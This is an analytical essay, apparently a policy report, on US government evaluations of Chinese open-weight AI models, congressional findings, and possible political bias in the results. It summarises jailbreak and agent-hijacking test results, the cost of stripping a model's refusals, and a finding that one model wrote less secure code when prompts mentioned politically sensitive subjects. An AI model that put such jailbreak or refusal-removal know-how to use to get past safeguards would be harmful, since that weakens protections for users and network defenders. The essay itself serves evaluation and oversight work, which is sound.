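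CAISI has a more direct role in purchasing through its agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government. According to NIST, the agreement will support AI evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, GSA's platform for giving agencies access to AI models. At that stage an agency can still choose another model or insist on a filter. The agency has to compare complete services, including the host's filters and prices, so it needs different information from what CAISI's public reports provide. Since civilian agencies are not allowed to use DeepSeek, the agreement will probably affect American models most.

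Private customers often have no such help. Microsoft once announced that it had tested DeepSeek's R1 before hosting it. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and leaves the assessment to the customer. This example comes from *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 Just Security article by a former State Department official. The article proposes that NIST turn tests for jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and political slant into a pass-or-fail standard for models from any country.

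NIST can't make such a standard binding, but buyers can, as they did when NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information became a condition of defence contracts. The author estimates that CAISI would need $60 million a year for regular testing. Congress gave NIST $10 million for the 2026 financial year to evaluate Chinese frontier models and estimate how far they trail American ones, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026). That mandate helps explain why CAISI's 2026 reports emphasise the lag in months.

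### The House report of 20 November

Two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published a 50-page report called "Beijing's AI Playbook". Their committees began the inquiry in April by writing to American companies that used Chinese open-weight models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The table combines details from Bot Mutiny, IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) and Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

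| Company | Chinese models | Use | Ease of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, on servers in the United States | An assistant handling about 80,000 exchanges a day, and summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day | Not reported |
| DoorDash | 25 model families, each with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000 | Various; one is part of a larger system | Up to six months for that one, almost immediate for most others |
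| Anysphere, maker of the programming tool Cursor | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | The base for Composer 2, its own coding model | Plans to "explore phasing out" Chinese models |

The committees chose these companies as illustrations, so the cases can't show how common such use is. Such use is also hard to count. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer, and outsiders learned what Composer 2 was built on only when an independent developer worked it out.

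Chinese models accounted for 41% of a year's downloads on the leading site for open models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports from the committees' findings that, in August, 60% of the text that American customers sent through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. These broader figures are hard to interpret because they have the same weaknesses as CAISI's adoption counts from 2025.

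Anysphere attributed its plan to "geopolitical risk", not to any test result. Its new owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models and so also has a commercial reason to replace Moonshot's.

The committees found that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance drove adoption of Chinese models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, but Uren points out that the report doesn't estimate what it costs a company to run a model itself. Token prices are also a poor guide to the cost of a finished task, and CAISI's two comparisons of that cost had given opposite results.

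In their foreword, which the House Homeland Security Committee published with the report, the chairmen cite NIST's work to argue that Chinese models have become dangerous at hacking. They write that NIST identified the model from Zhipu, another name for Z.ai, as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. They don't give the model's version or the date of the finding. CAISI's published assessment of a Z.ai model covers GLM-5.2, and six days after its release the joint test with UK AISI showed that Kimi K3 was better at hacking. If the chairmen mean GLM-5.2, their claim was out of date by 23 July. If they mean GLM-5.3, which came out in August, they must be relying on a later test that NIST does not appear to have published.

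The chairmen also reject the assumption that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. Their evidence is a September statement by an unnamed American developer that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier. That five-month gap is close to six and falls within UK AISI's July estimate of four to seven months. Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 in overall ability, according to Tom's Hardware.

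If the developer's claim is correct, anyone can now download abilities that in April Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell widely. But the developer competes with Zhipu, and no government has published a test that confirms the claim.

The report also gives figures for removing a model's refusals, which CAISI chose not to test. For an estimated $4,400, someone could cut the newest Zhipu model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. If removing GLM-5.2's refusals is about as cheap, its good results on openly malicious requests are a poor guide to what a criminal with a few thousand dollars could do with it.

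The foreword cites attacks on South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A ban on federal purchases would not have prevented those attacks, because criminals could still download the weights.

### Hidden faults and a ban by origin

The committees' fifth finding is that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". Their evidence includes research showing that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions a subject politically sensitive in China. According to Just Security, the security company CrowdStrike found that such prompts made DeepSeek's R1 up to 50% more likely to produce code with severe flaws.

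A standard programming benchmark would miss this effect because its tasks rarely mention such subjects and it usually checks whether a program works, not whether an attacker could break into it. Evaluators could look for the effect by giving a model the same task for a neutral customer and for, say, a Tibetan exile group, then comparing how often the code has security flaws. If the rate rose from 20% to 30%, they would need a few hundred attempts of each kind to be confident that the difference was not due to chance.

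Uren finds the section on risk "a bit handwavy" and suspects that every AI system has risks that are hard to detect. He is right that a general warning gives a buyer little to act on. The CrowdStrike result is more useful because CrowdStrike found a specific fault that others can test for. But it found the fault in R1, a model from January 2025, and the result doesn't show that current Chinese models share it.

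Uren finds the precautions the companies described reassuring. DoorDash treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. It also checks downloaded files against cryptographic hashes to detect alterations, and accepts only secure file formats. These measures protect against tampering and some hijacking, but finding a subtle flaw in code that a model wrote would require a security review of the code. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies would "as always" ignore security to save money, which doesn't fit DoorDash's account of its own practice.

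The report makes 12 recommendations, including systematic evaluation of Chinese models. Another would require companies to document which AI models their products contain and where those models came from. The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process. Agencies could not spend federal cybersecurity grants on Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

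The ban would apply even to a Chinese model that passed every test, unless an agency obtained a waiver. The test results would therefore matter mainly to private companies and allied governments, and perhaps in deciding on waivers. An article in Just Security also supports restrictions but recommends starting with published tests, because a ban without them "looks arbitrary to businesses and allied governments".

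Uren supports a different recommendation, a national programme to develop American open-weight models. It would give developers public computing power, shared testing facilities, federal customers and lawful access to leading American models for training. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to resist the last part, because it would let rivals train on their models' outputs. He thinks the larger danger is that American companies fail to offer anything as good and cheap as the Chinese models. The committees noted that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent independent comparison, behind six Chinese ones.

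### How a 2025 finding reached a 2026 policy paper

Just Security's article uses a CAISI finding without giving its date or the model tested. It describes an "elevated susceptibility to prompt injection" in Chinese models generally, although CAISI's figure from September 2025 was for a single DeepSeek model. The table compares this and two similar claims with what CAISI had published by August 2026.

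| Claim in Just Security | Earlier CAISI result | Result the article leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models are more susceptible to prompt injection | R1-0528 did 12 times worse than GPT-5 and Opus 4 (September 2025) | No public attack text hijacked GLM-5.2 (July 2026) |
| Chinese models' safeguards are "consistently weak" | R1-0528 answered 94% of jailbroken requests (September 2025) | GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak (July 2026) |
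| Alignment with the Communist Party deepens "with every new Chinese model" | DeepSeek's models repeated more of its narratives than American ones (September 2025) | In Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as the older R1-0528 (December 2025) |

The author counts five CAISI reports on Chinese models, apparently including the one on GLM-5.2, but leaves out that report's results. This makes the pattern look more uniform than it is, although GLM-5.2 was still easier to hijack than the closed American models.

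The article also says that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. This probably refers to part of the jailbreak test, since R1-0528 complied with 94% of requests overall. The claim about deepening political alignment has the least support, because CAISI has published no test for Chinese government narratives since December 2025.

The government caused some of the delay between testing and policy. The same author, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls that the US institute tested R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, and that the results then "languished" inside the Commerce Department for months. If this is accurate, the government had test results on R1 while Taiwan and others were banning DeepSeek without any test results. CAISI has published no hijacking results on a DeepSeek model since those of September 2025.

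## Whether rivalry with China has shaped the conclusions

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad and limits the computing power that Chinese developers can buy or rent. The department recently tightened its rules on how data centres lend capacity to Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A finding that Chinese models lag makes both policies look successful. That is a good reason to check the reports for bias, although it doesn't make the numbers wrong. Rivalry influenced which models got a public report and how the department presented the first one. There is much less sign of it in the scores, and officials keen to beat China had no reason to want some of the later findings.

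### Hartford's charge and the replies to it

The developer Eric Hartford makes the fullest case that the September 2025 report was advocacy. He calls it "a political hit piece disguised as science" and argues mainly from motive, pointing out that the White House ordered the work in its AI Action Plan and that the Commerce Secretary announced the result as an American victory. He thinks nobody would have written the report if DeepSeek hadn't threatened American companies' market share. He objects to the government calling this security research, not to its promoting its own industry. He also says Americans would have called it protectionism if China had published such a report on Meta's Llama because people could jailbreak it.

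They probably would have, and they might have been right about the motive. But anyone could have downloaded Llama and checked whether the jailbreak worked. Hartford's comparison is a good way to expose a double standard, but it can't show whether CAISI's figures were wrong. He has a stake in the dispute too, since he publishes models with their refusals removed and needs open weights to make them.

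Some Chinese commentators are more concerned with power than with market share. In *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the Chinese business site Huxiu republished a translation of a report on Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, with a critical introduction. The introduction argues that the United States can turn products the whole world uses into weapons, as when it restricted Russia's use of some American software after the war in Ukraine began. It says Chinese models threaten that advantage, so American hawks invoke "security threats" to lobby for holding China down. This would explain why Washington tracks the adoption of Chinese models as well as their ability. But the introduction criticizes a think tank's policy paper and doesn't dispute any of CAISI's measurements.

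Chinese officials have mostly answered a different accusation, that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The Associated Press (2026) quotes a ministry statement that blamed American "anxiety and double standards", and foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who credited China's progress to self-reliance. These replies do not address K3's test scores.

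A milder view is that the measurements are sound and only the presentation is political. Hartford concedes much of this. He says that, apart from the inflammatory language, NIST "demonstrated" that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak, sometimes repeat Chinese government positions and do slightly worse on some benchmarks. Apart from his complaint about private tests, he mostly disputes what these results mean.

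The reaction to Kimi K3 in Hong Kong is another reason to separate the scores from how they are presented. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, accepted the joint US-UK scores and wrote that they challenged Washington's "brewing anxiety" about Chinese open-source AI. Shen and Commerce Secretary Lutnick were both responding to findings that a Chinese model was far behind, but Lutnick had treated DeepSeek's poor scores as a warning, while Shen treated K3's as a reason for calm.

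Others think a rival's models need public testing whatever the motive. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, took this position in a letter to two White House officials, published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He values CAISI's reports partly because they help businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms", but he also argues that open findings benefit all later research. In Just Security, a former State Department official adds that a Chinese model on a local server still brings Beijing's version of history into search engines and business software. That exposure would exist even if Washington's motives were entirely commercial.

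This third position is the strongest. No Chinese developer has an agreement with CAISI, so a public report is the main way for a bank or hospital to learn what the US government found. An impure motive does little harm if outsiders can rerun the tests. This justifies testing Chinese models in public, but not limiting such reports to Chinese models.

### Whom CAISI tests in public

All five publications from September 2025 to July 2026 are about Chinese models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. American models appear in them only for comparison. NIST's June 2026 list of CAISI's work includes the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, cooperation agreements and guidance for evaluators. A shorter NIST list from August includes the reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K3. Neither list includes a comparable report on a released American model. The nearest equivalents are the US and UK institutes' 2024 reports on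 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which predate CAISI's current name and duties.

Pre-deployment testing explains part of this. CAISI tests American models by agreement and reports its findings privately to their developers, so the public record does not show all the scrutiny these models receive. It is also reasonable to tell a developer about a flaw before making it public, especially when the developer can still fix it.

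That explanation doesn't work for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. CAISI could have downloaded it and published a report, just as it did with DeepSeek's models, and OpenAI could not have fixed copies that people already had. gpt-oss also deserved a report for the two usual reasons, danger and popularity, since it had beaten DeepSeek V3.1 at hacking and drawn more early downloads than R1. By 2026 the leading open-weight models were Chinese, which made the focus on them easier to defend.

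Confidentiality doesn't fully explain the gap for closed models either. CAISI already publishes American models' scores, including GPT-5.5's result at attacking browser software. It could use the same data for a report on GPT-5.5 that leads with that model's weaknesses.

The publication record after June 2026 looks more political. Administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, directed CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the president's executive order. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises it. In a letter of 30 June, Budd asked the White House to let publication resume and particularly praised the reports on Chinese models. CAISI published reports on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, and has apparently published no evaluation of any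 model since.

The one related publication was October's DualChem benchmark, for which FedScoop gives only overall figures.

The July reports have an innocent explanation. Z.ai's weights were public and Moonshot had promised to release K3's, so neither report could reveal a developer's secrets in the way a report on an unreleased American model might. Still, after officials ordered a halt, the public learned about weaknesses in two Chinese models and no American ones.

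The government has been hard on an American company in other ways. In June it made Anthropic take its released model Fable 5 offline because officials feared that users could use prompts to bypass its protections against cyberattacks and bioweapons. The journalist Amrith Ramkumar told PBS it was the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company that its model was unsafe for the public. Earlier in the year, according to Gizmodo, the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". No Chinese developer has had to withdraw a model in this way, partly because a government can't switch off weights that people have already downloaded.

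The Fable 5 case is strong evidence that Washington does not treat only Chinese models as dangerous. But Ramkumar also said that few specifics were known. The order Anthropic received hurt it far more than a public report hurts a Chinese developer, and the public has much less evidence for judging the order than for judging those reports, which include scores that anyone can dispute.

CNAS would make the focus on China a formal policy. According to Huxiu, it wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese model release, covering jailbreaks and agent hijacking. CAISI took a week for DeepSeek V4 Pro and for Kimi K3, and 31 days for GLM-5.2. The two one-week evaluations were the narrowest, with no hijacking results. A three-day deadline would leave even less time to check that the model is installed correctly, and installation mistakes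 usually make a model look weaker than it is. Haste could bias a report against a Chinese model without anyone intending it.

### Comparison models and test choices

Evaluators make many small decisions, and a biased team could make most of them favor the same side. The table lists choices, taken from four of the reports, that made the Chinese model look worse or better.

| Report | Made the Chinese model look worse | Made the Chinese model look better |
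|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, September 2025 | Compared it with the best American score on each test; left gpt-oss out of the main hijacking figure | Used DeepSeek's most secure model for the main security figures |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Gave one puzzle test as much weight as all of software engineering | Ran it with the settings and system prompt that DeepSeek recommended |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Added no filter in the misuse tests, while American models kept theirs | Left the puzzle test out of the named benchmarks; used Z.ai's own prompt for mathematics |
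| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Compared it with the average of unnamed top American models | None obvious |

Some of the choices favor the Chinese models and others count against them, and most have a technical reason. Dropping the puzzle test is especially hard to explain as bias against China, because in May that test had produced about a third of the gap between V4 and GPT-5.5. But counting the choices doesn't show how much each one mattered, and the joint Kimi K3 report has the most one-sided set of choices.

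Over time, the choice of comparison models also made it harder to separate the effect of nationality from that of openness. In September 2025, the models compared with DeepSeek's included at least one American open-weight model, gpt-oss. In the security tests for GLM-5.2, the American models were Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5, all closed. The open-weight models that CAISI named were GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, all Chinese. Any difference between the two groups could come from where the developers are based or from the filters that only the closed models had. CAISI could have avoided this by including one American open-weight model.

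This also affects one of CAISI's favourable conclusions. In its summary, CAISI suggests only that GLM-5.2 may resist hijacking better than the other "PRC open-weight models" it evaluated. In the section on hijacking, it calls GLM-5.2 "probably" more robust than other open-weight models in general, a broader claim than a comparison with the models it names can support.

CAISI's questions were political from the start because the Action Plan's request covered only Chinese Communist Party talking points. But CAISI published no censorship results after December 2025. That test reliably produced bad results for Chinese models, so an agency out to discredit them would have kept using it.

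Since then the reports have concentrated on hacking, where the American lead also tends to be largest. The joint test of Kimi K3 covered only hacking, though K3 ranked third in the world on a general index that month. Someone who read only the government's report would think K3 was much further behind than it was in general use. But concern about hacking is not particular to the US, since UK AISI also measures the hacking ability of open-weight models, without sorting them by country. Software companies also need to know more urgently what attackers can do than how well a model solves mathematics problems.

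### Lutnick's statements and CAISI's wording

The next table compares the text that accompanied each evaluation. For the first evaluation, it also includes limits that CAISI stated in the full report.

| Publication | Officials quoted | Terms for China | Findings favourable to the Chinese model | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (30 September 2025) | Commerce Secretary Lutnick | "PRC", "CCP", "adversary", "foreign" | Rapidly growing use | None in the summary; in the full report, limits of the cost comparison and of some scores |
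| *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (12 December 2025) | None | "PRC", "CCP" | Better than earlier open-weight models; little censorship outside Chinese | Censorship scores not comparable with September's |
| *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (1 May 2026) | None | "PRC" | Cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven tests | Hacking score partly estimated; two tests left out of the cost comparison |
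| *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (17 July 2026) | None | "PRC" | Probably the best open-weight model; resisted every public hijacking attack | Users can remove its safeguards; hosted versions may behave differently |
| *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (23 July 2026) | None | "PRC", in a chart caption | Better than GLM-5.2; one complete attack on a simulated network | Score based on one benchmark; simulated network had no defenders |

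In NIST's announcement of the September report, Lutnick described the work as a test of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The announcement's own text also used "adversary" in listing CAISI's duties. After that, CAISI called China the "PRC", quoted no officials and gave its reports neutral titles.

Lutnick went further in a post on 1 October 2025, which Tom's Hardware reproduces. He wrote that DeepSeek lagged "especially in cyber and software engineering" and that these weaknesses showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. That doesn't follow, because a model that is bad at hacking is less useful to an attacker, and one that is bad at programming is just a poor tool. The hijacking results would have supported a security warning, but he cited the capability scores.

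He added that letting "our adversaries" control AI poses serious risks to American security. Control is a fair concern about DeepSeek's app, whose operator must answer to Beijing, but much less so about the weights that CAISI tested on its own servers, which DeepSeek can't alter or switch off. Hartford accuses NIST of deliberately blurring the difference between the app, a copy on the user's own machine and a copy on a trusted host. The accusation fits Lutnick's post better than CAISI's tests, which used downloaded weights throughout and did not measure where users' data went.

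The joint assessment of Kimi K3 quotes neither Lutnick nor any other American or British official. British involvement may have helped to keep politics out of it, since a patriotic quotation would be awkward in a report published with a foreign government. But the change came earlier, as NIST had quoted no official in its two preceding reports on Chinese models or in its report on Kimi K2 Thinking.

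In its summary of the GLM-5.2 findings, CAISI still hedges its praise more than its criticism. It calls the model "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release and says it "appears potentially" more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than its Chinese rivals. It says without such qualifiers that the safeguards allow help with exploits and block fewer biology questions than those of American models. The evidence mostly justifies this difference, though it could look like reluctance to praise a Chinese model. CAISI's automated search for hijacking attacks covered only one malicious task, so caution was appropriate. The finding that GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit tasks needed no hedge.

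### Omissions and unpublished results

Several omissions made American AI look better. In September 2025 NIST's key findings did not separate open from closed models, although DeepSeek's best model beat the American open-weight model on most tests. In May 2026 CAISI contrasted its results with DeepSeek's benchmark scores without mentioning that DeepSeek had said it was three to six months behind the frontier. The joint report on Kimi K3 does not name the American models.

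Other omissions had the opposite effect. CAISI published no hijacking or jailbreak results for Kimi K2 Thinking or DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's earlier models had done badly on those tests. It also didn't measure how a Chinese model behaves once someone has removed its refusals. That test would have produced alarming figures that would have greatly helped a campaign against open-weight models.

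Results that CAISI never published are the hardest omissions to assess. If officials approve only some of its reports, the overall picture can be misleading even when every published number is accurate. Outsiders can't rule this out because they have no list of the tests CAISI ran. The order to pause publication in June shows that White House officials could decide what the public saw.

That influence may have grown since. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). The centre has no permanent director. The administration fired one in April after only days in the job, and his successor resigned after a few months.

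Critics quoted in the article worry that the government could alter or mute findings to please American technology companies, and they don't expect the pressure to fall mainly on reports about China. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice says the administration frames model safety as a matter of national security that requires secrecy, which overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The request to report to the White House came too late to have influenced the five reports, but is a good reason to examine any later ones more closely.

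### Findings that were inconvenient for Washington

A finding that a Chinese model is good at hacking can run against one American interest and serve another. It embarrasses an official who wants to show that America is winning, but it helps someone who wants restrictions on Chinese models. Many of CAISI's findings that look like admissions are of this kind, such as Kimi K3's complete attack on a simulated network, so they are weak evidence that CAISI is independent.

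CAISI also published results that favored the Chinese models. It listed among its key findings that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart on most tests, which reversed one of the main findings of September 2025. GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack and refused most openly malicious hacking requests, whereas poor safeguards had been the strongest argument against DeepSeek. NIST described Kimi K2 Thinking as "relatively uncensored" in English, Spanish and Arabic. No law required CAISI to compare prices or to run the hijacking tests on GLM-5.2, and it could have left these results out.

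These findings are the best evidence that CAISI's staff report what they measure. They also weaken Hartford's charge as applied to the whole series, though he made it about the first report, before the others existed. He could fairly reply that a cabinet secretary endorsed the unflattering report and none endorsed the more favourable ones, which helps explain why the older, harsher findings still appear in policy papers.

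CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 was within the range of independent estimates, though at the high end. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI czar, said in June 2026 that the American lead was only six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). If CAISI had inflated the lag to flatter American companies, its estimate would probably stand out more from the others.

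### The incentive to overstate the threat

Rivalry can also lead officials to make Chinese models look stronger or more dangerous than they are. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security. Its summary opened by quoting an unnamed American AI executive, who said the US's supposed 18-month lead was "closer to three months". An executive may gain from saying the lead is narrow, because that supports arguments for public money, tighter export controls on chips and lighter regulation at home. Less than six months later Lutnick announced that DeepSeek was far behind, although its newest model had improved greatly in the meantime. The two descriptions differ more because of their purposes than because of changes in the technology.

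The chairmen's report of November 2026 finds both that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models and that the risks are increasing as the models become more capable (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Both can be true, since a copied skill works as well against a hospital's network as an original one, but they support different policies. Blocking access to American models should slow Chinese developers down if they depend heavily on those models' outputs, but otherwise the American lead may shrink anyway. CAISI's benchmarks can't settle how much Chinese developers depend on American models, because they measure what a model can do, not how it learned to do it.

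The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about the two companies in 2012, but some carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying their cheap equipment, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The comparison is a good argument for early warnings, but it probably exaggerates how hard it would be to stop using a Chinese model, since DoorDash expected to be able to replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately.

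Government tests can also overstate danger by counting hacking ability only as a threat. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a help to defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai has an obvious commercial reason to promote the model this way, and it acknowledged that it can't control how people modify the model once its weights are public. But Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help. No CAISI report estimates how much a Chinese model would help defenders, so a government relying on these reports would weigh the risks without the benefits.

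The US and UK testers could have exaggerated the danger of Kimi K3, which had completed a simulated attack on a whole network in one of ten attempts and whose weights Moonshot was about to release. UK AISI and CAISI instead led with the finding that it performed "significantly below" the newest leading models, and stated the limits of the simulation. That presentation risks understating the danger. K3's distance from the best American models matters for comparing the two countries, but a small company with a poorly defended network needs to know whether K3 can break in.
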